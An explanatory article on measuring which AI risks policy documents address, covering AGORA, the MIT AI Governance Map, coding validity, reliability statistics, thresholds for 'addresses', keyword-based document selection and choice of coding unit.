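# Measuring which AI risks policy documents address: the validity of automated coding

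## What policy-text coding is and how it reached AI governance

Policy-text coding is the practice of sorting passages of laws, party programmes and other political documents into categories, so that researchers can count what the documents contain. Political scientists have done this by hand and by computer for decades, and have recently started using large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In AI governance, research teams use the method to measure which AI risks laws, bills and standards address.

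The number of US federal AI documents that address environmental harm depends on what counts as addressing it. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used a language model's ratings of 684 federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The model rated each document from 1 to 3 on each risk. A 1 meant no mention, a 2 meant a brief mention with no specific measures, and a 3 meant clear procedures for dealing with the risk, typically a paragraph or more. For environmental harm, 36 documents received a 2 and two received a 3. The count is therefore 38 documents (5.6%) if a brief mention is enough, and two (0.3%) if clear procedures are required. Anyone who writes that "38 documents address environmental harm" is using the first definition, perhaps without noticing.

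Other choices also affect the figure. The 684 documents include both proposals and enacted law, so leaving out the proposals could change both answers. If a count is only two, one document wrongly rated 3 makes up half of it.

### One provision, several coders

Suppose a bill contains this section, invented for the purpose:

> (a) Congress finds that the training of artificial intelligence systems consumes large amounts of electricity.
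> (b) The operator of a data center that trains such systems shall report its electricity use to the Secretary of Energy each year.
> (c) The Secretary may award grants for the use of artificial intelligence to detect water pollution.

A code is a category that a coder assigns to a piece of text. The code here is "environmental harm", which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) define in *The AI Risk Repository* as harm that AI systems cause through data centers' energy use or the materials and carbon footprint of AI hardware. It is one of 24 categories, which they call risk subdomains, in a taxonomy they built from dozens of earlier classifications of AI risk.

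The coder can be a person, a word list or a language model, and they can easily disagree about this section. A word list containing "pollution", "emissions" and "climate" matches paragraph (c), which funds an environmental use of AI, but misses the other two. A person told to code only operative text (the parts of a legal document that require, permit, fund or forbid something) picks (b), because (a) is a finding and orders nothing. A language model told to code any mention could reasonably pick both (a) and (b). A strict reader might reject even (b), since it requires a report on electricity and never mentions harm.

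The codebook defines each code and gives the rules for assigning it, and its writers have to settle such cases in advance. AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, is the hand-coded collection from which Hung and colleagues took their documents. Its codebook entry for "bias", printed in Arnold, Schiff and colleagues' *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, has a definition (the document governs undesirable biases in the outputs of AI systems), a sample provision that makes employers audit their automated hiring tools, and a few keywords that may signal the code.

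Labels are not much use without the right definitions. In their appendix, Hung and colleagues print the definition of cyberattacks and weapons under the name "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", and the definition of fraud under the name for cyberattacks. Slattery and colleagues pair them the other way round, so the two names are probably swapped. The ratings may still be good, but a reader cannot tell from the table whether 160 federal documents mention AI fraud and 112 mention AI weapons and attacks, or the reverse.

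The coding unit is the piece of text that receives a code, such as a sentence, a section or a whole document. The counting unit is what researchers count in the published result, usually the document. If a coder accepts any mention, coding the invented section by sentence yields two coded units out of three, while coding it as a whole yields one out of one. The bill adds one to a count of documents either way.

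When a large law covers AI among other subjects, AGORA's staff split out the AI-related parts and treat each one as a document. A count of documents can therefore be much higher than a count of laws. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examines 147 documents that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 are parts of the annual defense authorization acts, and the other 36 come from only 19 laws.

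### Reliability, validity and the path from concept to score

Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent coding gives the same codes. Validity is the extent to which the codes measure the concept that researchers say they measure. A coder can be very reliable and still have little validity. For example, a word list returns identical codes on every run, including the same mistake about water pollution.

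The MIT AI Governance Map, which produced the ratings Hung and colleagues used, provides a less obvious case. One of its codes is "governance failure", the risk that regulation and oversight fail to keep up with AI. To qualify under the project's rubric, a document must describe how a governance body might fail, not just describe the body. In a note to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the project team wrote that the model did not apply this code well enough for them to conclude that governance failure was among the most covered risks. The team also found that the model tends to assign coverage too readily when a document contains governance-related language. Such a model could give the same document the same wrong rating a hundred times, and a test that only compared the runs would show perfect agreement.

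Political scientists commonly take their account of validity from Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, who divide the path from an idea to a number into four levels. Applied to environmental harm, the levels look like this:

1. The background concept is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a term. For environmental harm from AI it might include electricity, cooling water, mining for chip materials, and the use of AI to find more oil.
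2. The systematized concept is the specific formulation that a group of researchers adopts, usually with an explicit definition. Here it is the one about data-center energy and hardware.
3. The indicator is the procedure that produces scores. Here it is the three-point rubric, together with the model that applies it and the instructions the model receives.
4. The score is the result for one case, such as a 2 for a particular bill.

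Researchers move down the list to design a measurement, and back up when odd scores lead them to fix the indicator or rethink the definition. Adcock and Collier consider a measurement valid when its scores can be meaningfully interpreted in terms of the systematized concept. They deliberately leave the background concept out of this test.

This separates objections to the definition from objections to the measurement, which people often confuse. Checking the model's scores against the definition can settle whether it was wrong to give a 2 to a bill about AI and water pollution. It can't settle whether the map should cover AI's role in oil extraction, because that is an objection to the definition itself.

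Adcock and Collier also found 37 different adjectives attached to the word "validity" and proposed simplifying the vocabulary to one validity with several kinds of evidence for it. Content validation examines whether the indicator captures what the definition includes. Convergent validation compares the scores with other measures of the same concept, for example a model's codes with those of human readers. Nomological (or construct) validation tests whether the scores match what well-supported hypotheses predict, for example that bills about data centers score higher on environmental harm than bills about military recruitment.

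Language models add their own problem at the second level. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, illustrate it with the word "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or an issue, while CAMEO, a coding scheme for political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy. A language model learns a general sense of "protest" in training, and it may apply that sense even when the prompt contains the full codebook. Its codes would then reflect this background concept instead of the researchers' definition. This is more likely when researchers give the model only a label or a one-line description, as many do.

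### Measuring the errors

To see how well a coder performs, researchers compare its codes with a reference, in practice the considered judgement of careful human readers. Imagine 500 documents, 40 of which truly address environmental harm under the definition in use:

| | Truly addresses the risk | Truly does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder assigned the code | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Coder did not assign it | 10 | 440 | 450 |
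| Total | 40 | 460 | 500 |

Four quantities come straight out of the table:

- Precision is the share of assigned codes that are correct: 30 of 50, or 60%.
- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of true cases that receive the code: 30 of 40, or 75%.
- Specificity is the share of true non-cases that the coder leaves without the code: 440 of 460, or about 96%.
- Prevalence is the true share of units to which the code applies: 40 of 500, or 8%.

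The coder counts 50 documents, or 10%, which is a quarter too high. Even at 96% specificity, it produces 20 false alarms because there are so many irrelevant documents. Precision falls further as the risk gets rarer. If recall and specificity stay the same but only 4 of the 500 documents address the risk, the coder finds 3 of them and wrongly flags about 22 others, which lowers precision to 12%.

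Methodologists have long disagreed about whether unreliable scores can be valid. Adcock and Collier report that some reserve the word "validity" for the absence of systematic error, so scores with a lot of random error may still be valid because they are right on average. Others require both kinds of error to be absent. The first view gives little reassurance about a count of rare codes, because random mistakes do not cancel out. A coder that reversed 5% of its decisions at random would miss 2 of the 40 true cases in the table and add 23 false ones, for a count of 61.

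Simple agreement is misleading for a similar reason. The coder in the table agrees with the reference on 470 of 500 documents, or 94%. But a coder that never assigned the code at all would reach 92%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each coder assigned codes at their usual rate without reading the text. In the table, $p_o$ is 0.94. The coder assigns the code to 10% of documents and the reference to 8%, so by chance both would assign it 0.8% of the time (0.10 × 0.08) and both would withhold it 82.8% of the time (0.90 × 0.92). That makes $p_e$ 0.836, and kappa is 0.104 divided by 0.164, or about 0.63. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and the coder that never assigns the code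 gets a kappa of zero.

When a code is very rare, kappa can be low even though the coders disagree about only a few documents. Arnold and colleagues had such skewed data when they tested AGORA's hand coding, and they reported other coefficients. They gave the same 21 documents to two separate pairs of people, each made up of an annotator and someone who checked the annotator's work. The pairs' agreement, measured with Gwet's AC1, which is designed for data with high agreement, was 0.83 overall but ranged from 0.43 to 1 for individual codes. The overall figure is respectable, but it is not much help to a researcher whose question depends on one of the codes near 0.43.

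### From party manifestos to language models

Much of this apparatus was developed for hand coding. The Manifesto Project began in 1979, when political scientists set out to compare party election programmes across countries. Its coders divide each programme into quasi-sentences, pieces of text that each make one statement, and assign each piece a policy category. In a later experiment, coders who applied the scheme to the same text often disagreed. The version that Halterman and Keith used has 142 categories, and the typical piece of text is 16 words long. In 1993 Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones started the Policy Agendas Project, whose coders sort congressional hearings, bills and other records by topic so that researchers can track government attention over decades.

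Word lists predate both projects. In the 1960s, Philip Stone and colleagues at Harvard built the General Inquirer, a program that counted words in predefined categories. This method costs almost nothing per document and avoids the fatigue of human coding, but it cannot distinguish a provision that limits pollution from one that merely contains the word "pollution".

Trained classifiers came next. Researchers code a sample by hand, and a program learns from it which patterns of words go with each code. This method takes some account of meaning again, but it requires a lot of hand coding. One dataset that Halterman and Keith used, on political violence in Pakistan, has almost 21,000 training examples for 12 categories.

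Language models seemed to make hand-coded training examples unnecessary, because a researcher can describe a category in plain English and have the model code the text. Early results were mixed. In the earlier work that Halterman and Keith review, Gilardi and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT beat crowd workers at several labelling tasks, whereas Ziems and colleagues (2024) found, across 25 benchmarks, that language models without task-specific training rarely did better than a carefully tuned classifier. Halterman and Keith tested four small open models and found that they followed codebooks poorly until trained on hand-coded examples. Models have improved a lot since then, so these scores are poor evidence of how well current models perform. It can still be unclear whose definition of a category a model is applying.

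### AGORA and the MIT AI Governance Map

AGORA belongs to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and was built with researchers at Purdue University. It opened in beta in July 2024. Arnold and colleagues write that it then held 168 fully annotated documents, 140 of them US federal laws and regulations or sections of them, and that another 278 documents were in preparation. By March 2026 it had passed 1,000 documents. Its codebook has 77 codes in five groups: risk factors, harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance and areas of application. People assign all the codes, following instructions to consider only operative text and ignore material unrelated to AI. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, a language model drafts summaries of the documents but does not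 assign codes. The archive leaves out general laws that apply to AI without being about it, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so existing law may cover an AI risk that no document in AGORA addresses.

The MIT AI Governance Map adds a second, machine-assigned set of codes to the same documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative runs it in collaboration with CSET researchers. In October 2025, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues announced the pilot, with over 950 documents, in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the team chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. Six documents are a weak test of how well a model codes rare risks. If environmental harm appears in 5.6% of documents, a random sample of six would contain, on average, about 0.34 documents that mention it.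 The current map covers more than 1,000 documents from a snapshot of AGORA taken on 23 March 2026, and rates them on the 24 risk subdomains as well as on economic sectors and other features. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that it has evaluated the method for reliability and that a systematic validation study is still under way.

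## Deciding what counts as addressing a risk, and in which documents

Before coding documents, researchers have to decide what it means for a document to address a risk, and which documents to examine. Hand coding made the first decision hard to avoid because annotators need detailed instructions, but a language model will produce plausible labels without them. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), a paper on how social scientists use these models, describes this as failing silently.

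The paper also argues that neither a more accurate model nor a later statistical correction can repair a poor definition. Suppose the question is how many laws require companies to act on a risk, but any mention of the risk counts under the codebook. Even a perfect model would then measure only how many laws mention the risk. Correcting the model's output against human coders wouldn't help, because they follow the same codebook.

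### Four meanings of "addresses"

A document can address a risk in at least four senses, which form a rough ladder:

1. It uses words that people associate with the risk.
2. It acknowledges the risk, by describing it as a danger or a problem.
3. It contains an operative provision about the risk, such as an order, a ban or a grant.
4. It attaches an enforceable duty: someone has to act, and a penalty, audit, licence or oversight body stands behind the requirement.

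The invented bill about data centers contains the first three: the word "pollution", a finding that acknowledges the risk (if the coder accepts heavy electricity use as a harm) and a reporting requirement. A fine of $10,000 for each day a report is late would turn that requirement into an enforceable duty.

The ladder is only rough, because a document can reach a higher rung without meeting the lower ones. A law could require sellers of hiring software to compare its results for men and women, but never use the word "discrimination" or explain why the comparison matters. A search for "discrimination" would miss that law and pick up others that use the word only in passing. The number of laws the search finds may therefore be lower than the number that act on the risk.

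Enforceable duties are probably the hardest to code, because many federal provisions impose duties on the government itself. One of the sample provisions that Arnold and colleagues print from AGORA's codebook requires the Secretary of Defense to set performance objectives for bringing AI into certain platforms and operations. Nobody is fined for neglecting this duty, but Congress can hold a hearing or cut a budget, and a codebook has to specify whether that makes a duty enforceable. AGORA has a field for documents that apply mainly to the government, so researchers can at least count them separately.

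### Three rules in use

The MIT AI Governance Map's three-point scale combines length and substance in a single score. A one-sentence ban doesn't fit a 2, because it is a specific measure, or a 3, because it is hardly comprehensive. Three paragraphs of congressional findings about a risk also fit neither score, because they are too long for a 2 and lack the measures required for a 3.

Hung and colleagues also describe the threshold for a 3 in two ways, neither of which depends on legal force. Their rubric requires governance measures with clear procedures, while their main text requires clear and specific references with multiple sentences of description. The long findings would meet the main text's threshold but not the rubric's.

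AGORA's annotators decide yes or no for each code. They consider only operative text and focus on what the document "explicitly states or clearly and directly implies". The Emerging Technology Observatory's documentation defines operative text as text with practical effect, which excludes tables of contents and explanatory preambles. The text need not be binding. AGORA's "evaluation" code covers both requiring and encouraging the evaluation of AI systems, so it doesn't distinguish a mandate from a suggestion. Other codes record fines, subsidies and similar incentives, but a document coded for both bias and fines may impose the fines for something other than bias.

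*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, follows the ladder more closely in scoring 21 laws, frameworks and company policies on 29 kinds of risk. A 0 means the risk isn't mentioned, and a 1 means it appears only in a preamble or statement of principles, without operative provisions. A 2 means the document contains specific requirements, guidelines or recommended practices, and a 3 means its provisions are backed by audits, penalties, licensing or oversight bodies. The author preferred to undercount, and so scored what documents mandate rather than what they imply. That choice is hard to reconcile with the scale, which gives a 2 for recommended practices even though they aren't mandatory.

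Scores can also depend on how coders treat implied content. AGORA's annotators could assign the bias code to the law on hiring software because the law's requirements make its purpose clear. A coder who reads the Forum rule strictly might give the same law a 0 for discrimination.

The table below applies the wording of the three rules to four invented passages about environmental harm. For AGORA, it assumes a yes-or-no code for that risk.

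| Passage | MIT map (1 to 3) | AGORA's rule | Forum matrix (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finding that data centers for AI emit a lot of carbon | 2 | No code | 1 |
| One sentence that makes operators report their emissions | Unclear | Code | 2 |
| The same sentence with a daily fine for late reports | Unclear | Code | 3 |
| Two pages of recommended procedures for cutting emissions, in a voluntary standard | 3 | Probably code | 2 |

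The Forum scale ranks the fine above the voluntary standard, but the MIT scale gives the standard its top score and may well rank the fine lower. An official who wants detailed language to borrow for a new rule would do better with the MIT scores, while a company lawyer who wants to know what can lead to a penalty needs something like the Forum scores. Publishing either ranking under the heading "risks that governance addresses" would be misleading.

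### How the threshold changes the ranking

Of the 684 US federal documents that Hung and colleagues examined, 332 mention AI system security, which covers weaknesses that attackers can exploit. Only 73 give it "good" coverage, the label for a score of 3. The share of federal AI documents that address AI system security is therefore almost half if any mention counts, but about a tenth if the coverage must be "good".

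The order of the risks changes too. The table gives the counts for nine of the 24 risk subdomains, with each one's rank among all 24 in brackets.

| Risk subdomain | Mentions (2 or 3) | Good coverage (3) | Good coverage as a share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security | 332 (1st) | 73 (2nd) | 22.0% |
| Governance failure | 267 (2nd) | 107 (1st) | 40.1% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 (3rd) | 71 (4th) | 27.2% |
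| Competitive dynamics | 251 (4th) | 41 (9th) | 16.3% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (5th) | 48 (joint 7th) | 26.1% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 (6th) | 72 (3rd) | 44.2% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 (joint 17th) | 17 (15th) | 44.7% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (joint 17th) | 10 (18th) | 26.3% |
| Environmental harm | 38 (joint 17th) | 2 (20th) | 5.3% |

Competitive dynamics falls from fourth place to ninth. In the MIT taxonomy, this is the risk that companies or states racing for advantage will release unsafe AI systems. It may drop because federal documents often discuss competition with other countries but rarely set out procedures for making it safer. There may also be a problem with the lower scores. A bill that urges the United States to win the AI race uses the right words but treats racing as a goal rather than a danger. We can't tell from the published counts how often the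 model gave such a bill a 2.

Counting only mentions would hide differences in how federal documents treat risks. Toxic content, AI pursuing its own goals and environmental harm have the same number of mentions, but toxic content gets good coverage more than eight times as often as environmental harm.

Governance failure has good coverage in the most documents, but it is the code that the MIT team did not trust the model to apply. Without it, the top three risks are AI system security (73 documents), lack of transparency (72) and lack of robustness (71). These counts are so close that two or three wrong ratings could reverse the order.

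Hung and colleagues also compare risks by depth, the share of documents mentioning a risk that give it good coverage. Toxic content ranks first and AI system security ranks 17th out of 23. AI welfare and rights is left out because no document mentions it. Depth measures how thoroughly documents treat a risk once they mention it, but a single document can change it a lot when the risk is rarely mentioned. Nine documents mention risks from interactions between several AI systems and only one gives them good coverage, yet the resulting depth of 11.1% is about twice that of environmental harm.

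The same ten risks rank highest whether they are ranked by mentions or by good coverage, but their order differs. Both definitions therefore support the claim that these ten get more attention in federal AI documents than the other 14, although competitive dynamics is among the five most addressed risks under only one of them.

### Finding documents by keyword

All these figures also depend on which documents went into the collection. Researchers often gather documents by searching a large database for keywords. This is harder than an ordinary web search, which only has to find one good page. A researcher counting laws needs all the relevant ones, or at least a set that doesn't favour one kind of law over another.

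King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, tested how well people choose keywords for selecting documents. They asked 43 people, mostly political science undergraduates at a highly selective college, to imagine 10,000 Twitter posts containing the word "healthcare" from around the time of a Supreme Court decision on Obamacare. The participants saw a sample of the posts and listed words to pick out those about Obamacare and exclude the rest. They then did the same for posts about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings.

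The median participant came up with eight words for Obamacare and seven for the bombings. Together, the 43 participants produced 149 different words for Obamacare, and 66% of these were each listed by only one person. For the bombings, the figure was 59%. No two people wrote the same list. Almost all the words were recognizably relevant, so the participants' problem was recall. King and colleagues link this to a known psychological effect in which seeing one related word helps people remember others, but seeing more than a few makes the rest harder to recall.

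The choice of list had a large effect on the results. King and colleagues used each participant's list to retrieve posts about the bombings, then measured the posts' average tone by scoring each word as negative, neutral or positive. With some lists, posts from the following month appeared extremely negative. With others, they appeared only slightly negative, or even fairly positive, because words such as "strong" retrieve expressions of community spirit. They note that a selection rule is guaranteed to avoid bias only if it is independent of what the researcher measures.

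Their remedy lets a computer suggest words and a person choose among them:

1. The researcher starts with a set of documents known to be relevant and a larger pool to search.
2. Statistical classifiers learn to tell the two sets apart.
3. The researcher takes the documents in the pool that the classifiers mistake for members of the relevant set, since these probably concern the same subject.
4. The computer ranks words by how well they separate those documents from the rest of the pool.
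5. The researcher picks useful words from the ranked lists, and can repeat the process with the new words.

Someone collecting AI bills could begin with bills that contain "artificial intelligence" and might discover "automated decision system" or "synthetic media" this way.

Keyword searches probably miss less in laws than the experiment with undergraduates and tweets suggests, because legal vocabulary changes more slowly than slang and a bill usually repeats its key terms. AI laws are still hard to search for, because lawmakers regulated algorithms, autonomous vehicles and automated decisions under those names before "AI" became the usual word. If drafters switch from "automated decision system" to "artificial intelligence", a search for the newer term will show a rise in AI legislation even if the number of rules stays the same.

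Many archives sort their contents by topic, so instead of searching by keyword, a researcher can take everything filed under "economy" or "technology". In *Automated Text Classification of News Articles*, Barberá, Boydstun and colleagues (2020) compared keyword searches with subject categories while measuring the tone of *New York Times* coverage of the economy. Both methods were reasonable, but they produced radically different collections of articles. The team recommends keyword searches over an archive's ready-made categories.

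This is compatible with what King and colleagues found. A keyword list can be wrong, especially if one person wrote it from memory, but other researchers can read it, run the search again and add the missing words. An archive's category, by contrast, comes from someone else's codebook, which may be unpublished or may have changed over the years.

*The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* (Langehennig, 2025) measures policy innovation by the number of AI bills a keyword search finds in each state, a measure Langehennig calls "somewhat blunt". She used keywords such as "artificial intelligence" and "AI" to identify bills from the 2023–2024 sessions of 43 state legislatures, and counted them at every stage from introduction to passage. North Dakota, Kentucky and Idaho each had one AI bill, while states with more professional legislatures, such as California and New York, had many more.

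That gap has other possible explanations. Professional legislatures have more staff and spend more days in session, so they may introduce more bills on every subject. Dividing each state's number of AI bills by its total number of bills would help test this. A state whose drafters prefer the word "algorithm" would also look less innovative than it is. The counts show how many bills containing certain words legislators introduced, but a claim about innovation needs further evidence.

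It is harder to check whether a search missed relevant documents than whether it returned irrelevant ones. Suppose a search excludes 10,000 bills, 50 of which are about AI. A researcher who reads a random sample of 200 will find one of the 50 on average, and has about a 37% chance of finding none. It is usually more efficient to take a list of relevant bills from an independent source, such as a law firm's tracker, and count how many the search finds.

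### What AGORA includes

Human screeners for AGORA include documents that "directly and substantively" address the development, deployment or use of AI. Documents on machine learning, algorithmic decisions, autonomous vehicles or synthetic media can qualify without using the term "artificial intelligence". A keyword search can miss such documents, which is one of its main weaknesses.

It doesn't remove the weakness completely, because screeners can only judge the documents that reach them. Arnold and colleagues list the sources: official databases such as Congress.gov and the Federal Register, trackers run by other organizations, and informal lists by researchers. Some documents come from saved queries run on larger datasets, so screeners may never see a document that the queries miss.

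"Substantively" excludes documents that refer to AI only in passing or in non-operative language, such as congressional findings or the explanatory text that accompanies a new regulation. This affects the lower rungs of the ladder, because a bill that warns about AI in its findings but has no operative text on AI stays out of the archive. Hung and colleagues therefore count mentions of a risk only among documents that have operative text on AI. The total number of federal documents that acknowledge the risk could be much higher.

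The word "directly" excludes older general laws such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, although a later regulation or guidance document that applies the Act to racially discriminatory AI would be in scope. Arnold and colleagues exclude general laws for practical reasons. The list of general laws that might apply to AI, which includes securities regulation and the common law of torts, is potentially endless, and lawyers can argue about whether any one of them applies.

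The exclusion is sensible for an archive, but it affects some risks more than others. Older laws already prohibit much discrimination and fraud, whether or not AI is involved. Lawmakers may therefore see less need for new AI laws on these subjects, which would make them look neglected in a count of AI documents. A new danger that no older law covers can appear only in AI documents. Two risks with equal counts in AGORA can therefore be covered by very different amounts of law.

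A single annotator makes each screening decision and consults colleagues in difficult cases. AGORA's reliability test covered only the coding, so it did not measure how often two screeners would disagree about including a document.

The Forum matrix has a different selection problem. Its author chose the 21 documents for prominence, geographic diversity and relevance to frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. Documents chosen for their relevance to frontier AI are likely to cover the control of powerful systems more than jobs or inequality. Economic risks had the lowest average score, perhaps partly because of this selection. King and colleagues warn about this kind of dependence.

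### Proposals, laws and American documents

AGORA labels each document as proposed, enacted or defunct. Hung and colleagues pool proposed and enacted documents, and explain that their coverage figures therefore mainly measure "documentary attention". A proposal is good evidence that at least one legislator or agency wanted to do something, but not that anyone has to do it. Members of Congress also reintroduce failed bills and file the same bill in both chambers, so one idea can be counted several times unless someone removes the duplicates.

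Leaving out proposals makes a count more relevant to current law, but it also delays when new risks show up in the count. Hung and colleagues found several enacted documents that took more than a year to pass, including one that took 664 days. A risk that lawmakers noticed recently may appear almost entirely in proposals.

AGORA also applies the label "enacted" broadly, to any document that officials have approved and finalized and that is in effect or soon will be. An agency's AI strategy could meet that definition without creating any duty for a company. A researcher interested in binding law has to filter by type of document as well as by status.

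Uneven geographic coverage limits the claims further. AGORA aims to include all in-scope federal laws and regulations enacted or proposed since 2020, and all executive orders issued since then. It collects state documents and everything else ad hoc, and the Emerging Technology Observatory warns that these parts are not necessarily comprehensive or representative. The MIT AI Risk Initiative similarly warns that the patterns in its map reflect the priorities and framing conventions of a mostly American, English-language and federal collection. Differences between the United States and China in these documents would partly reflect how thoroughly AGORA's staff have searched in each country.

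Comparisons over time have the same problem. In 2024 the annotators gave priority to adopted documents, but the archive now also aims to cover federal proposals. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) had reached version 1.30.0 by June, three months after the snapshot behind the current MIT map. According to the Observatory's *Announcing Expanded AGORA Collaboration*, teams from MIT and Carnegie Mellon University are joining Purdue's to add documents faster. If mentions of a risk double between two versions, lawmakers may have become more interested in it, or the staff may have added documents from a place where people were already interested in it. Comparing documents by their own dates within a single version avoids part of this problem, but it doesn't correct for uneven collection across years.

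### Matching the claim to the count

Each published claim needs a definition of "addresses" and a set of documents that fit it:

| Claim | What to count | Where to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal AI documents often bring up this risk | Mentions | Proposed and enacted federal AI documents |
| Members of Congress want to act on this risk | Operative provisions | Bills, including those that failed |
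| Federal AI law does something about this risk | Operative provisions | Enacted federal AI law still in force |
| Companies must act on this risk or face consequences | Enforceable duties on companies | All law in force, including general law |
| American law neglects this risk | Operative provisions, or their absence | Federal and state law, general law and court decisions |
| Governments worldwide neglect this risk | Operative provisions, or their absence | General and AI-specific law from a representative set of countries |

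The MIT map's mentions can support the claim that documents bring up a risk. Its "good" scores come closer to identifying operative provisions, but they leave out short provisions and can include voluntary procedures. AGORA's own codes are better suited to claims about what federal AI law does, if one of its 77 codes corresponds to the risk. Neither set of codes can establish that American law neglects a risk.

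In one summary of its map, the MIT AI Risk Initiative wrote that the emphasis on model safety suggests legislators are willing to devote attention and resources to it. The counts are reasonable evidence of attention but poor evidence of resources, because a brief mention allocates no money and a proposal may never pass. In another summary, the Initiative wrote more cautiously that coverage may reflect how mature a topic is in policy debates, whether legal or technical frameworks for it exist, or how closely it matches established regulatory concepts.

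A count of zero mentions is easier to interpret than a low one. The model found no mention of AI welfare and rights in any of the 684 federal documents. If the model missed none, those documents also contain no provisions or enforceable duties on the subject, so the result is zero whether we count mentions, provisions or enforceable duties. The result still depends on which documents were collected, since a state law denying legal personhood to AI systems would not be among the 684.

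## Choosing the unit: sentence, section or document

Two researchers can agree on what counts as addressing a risk, examine the same documents and still publish different figures, because one codes sentences and the other codes whole documents. This invented act is short enough to code by hand:

> Sec. 1. In this Act, a "covered facility" is a data center that trains artificial intelligence systems.
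> Sec. 2. The operator of a covered facility shall report its carbon emissions to the Secretary of Energy each year. The Secretary shall publish the reports.
> Sec. 3. An operator that violates section 2 shall pay $10,000 for each day of delay.
> Sec. 4. The Secretary of Defense shall test military artificial intelligence systems for weaknesses that attackers could exploit. The tests shall take place every year. The Secretary shall send the results to Congress.
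> Sec. 5. The Secretary of Defense may award scholarships for the study of artificial intelligence.

Suppose the code "environmental harm" applies to any unit with an operative provision about carbon emissions from AI. A strict coder who has read the whole act accepts only the first sentence of section 2. The share of the act that addresses environmental harm is then:

| Coding unit | Units with the code | Share |
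|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |
| Section | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Whole act | 1 of 1 | 100% |

Sentence, section and document codes can all be correct, but they don't all measure the same thing. A document code measures presence, which is whether the document addresses the risk at all. Sentence and section codes measure emphasis, which is the share of the document that deals with the risk. Researchers can work out presence from sentence or section codes, but they can't work out emphasis from a single code for the whole document.

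Presence is usually more useful for questions about legal duties, because a ban may take only one sentence. If Congress added 92 sentences about scholarships to the invented act, the emphasis on environmental harm would fall from 12.5% to 1%, but data center operators would have the same duties. Emphasis is better evidence of what the writers cared about.

The MIT AI Governance Map's three-point scale measures presence and detail, but not emphasis. A paragraph of clear procedures can score a 3 whether it appears in a one-page bill or a thousand-page act.

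### Quasi-sentences and natural sentences

The Manifesto Project measures emphasis in election programmes. *Manifesto Coding Instructions* (Volkens, 2002), the handbook for the project's coders, describes the basic data as the share of a programme devoted to each category. To calculate a share, coders first have to divide the programme into units. Ordinary sentences are an awkward choice because a sentence can contain one idea or several.

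The project's solution is the quasi-sentence, which Volkens defines as an argument, meaning the expression of one political idea or issue. Coders start from the grammatical sentence and split it wherever the sense changes. "We will cut taxes and reduce our military forces" contains two quasi-sentences. Coders assign each quasi-sentence one of 56 categories, except for some statements about Europe, which receive two.

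In one of Volkens's examples, a party promises new initiatives in international policy and then lists six: promoting peace, banning chemical weapons, refusing to deploy cruise missiles, starting talks on removing nuclear bases, increasing foreign aid and protecting refugees. The general promise and the six specific ones count as seven quasi-sentences, whether the party writes the six as a list or as one long sentence. Three of the seven, or 43% of the passage, go into the category for negative references to the military.

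But deciding where one idea ends takes judgement. The promises about chemical weapons, cruise missiles and nuclear bases all concern disarmament, and Volkens counts them as three units only because each is a distinct policy. A coder who treated them as one idea would have five units, one of them about the military, and report a military share of 20% instead of 43%. The two coders would agree on the category of every statement and still differ by more than a factor of two. Coders can also disagree about the categories themselves. As *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos* points out, nearly all manifestos have had only one coder, so the published data can't show where a second coder would have divided the text differently.

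Thomas Däubler, Kenneth Benoit, Slava Mikhaylov and Michael Laver examined whether coders need to split sentences at all. Benoit, Daubler and colleagues (2011), in *Coding Instructions and Dataset Description from Manifesto Text Unitization Study*, describe how the team built its data:

1. They took manifestos that the project's trained coders had already divided and coded by hand.
2. For each quasi-sentence, they recorded the code, the number of words and the natural sentence that contained it.
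3. They ended a natural sentence at a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or semicolon, but not at a colon. Each bullet point counted as a natural sentence of its own.
4. They kept the original coders' divisions, even where they might have disagreed with them.

With these records, researchers can compare the two units without having anyone code the text again. If new coders had worked with natural sentences, the researchers couldn't have told whether a difference came from the unit or the coders.

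Volkens's training exercise includes a sentence from the 1983 manifesto of Britain's Liberal/SDP Alliance that calls unemployment a scandal and lists its effects on careers, young people, national resources, industrial recovery, national unity and crime. The model solution divides this grammatical sentence into seven quasi-sentences in six categories. Under the rule about semicolons, it counts as three natural sentences, the last of which contains five quasi-sentences with five different codes. A coder who could give that natural sentence only one code would lose the other four.

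Such sentences affect the overall results only if they are common or the lost codes lean in one direction. The paper the team published in 2012 argued that natural sentences are valid units for analysing political texts. *Estimating Party Positions on Immigration* (Ruedin and Morales, 2017) relies on it in stating that the additional effort of splitting sentences "is not necessary". Natural sentences are also more practical, because software can find a full stop much more easily than the end of an idea.

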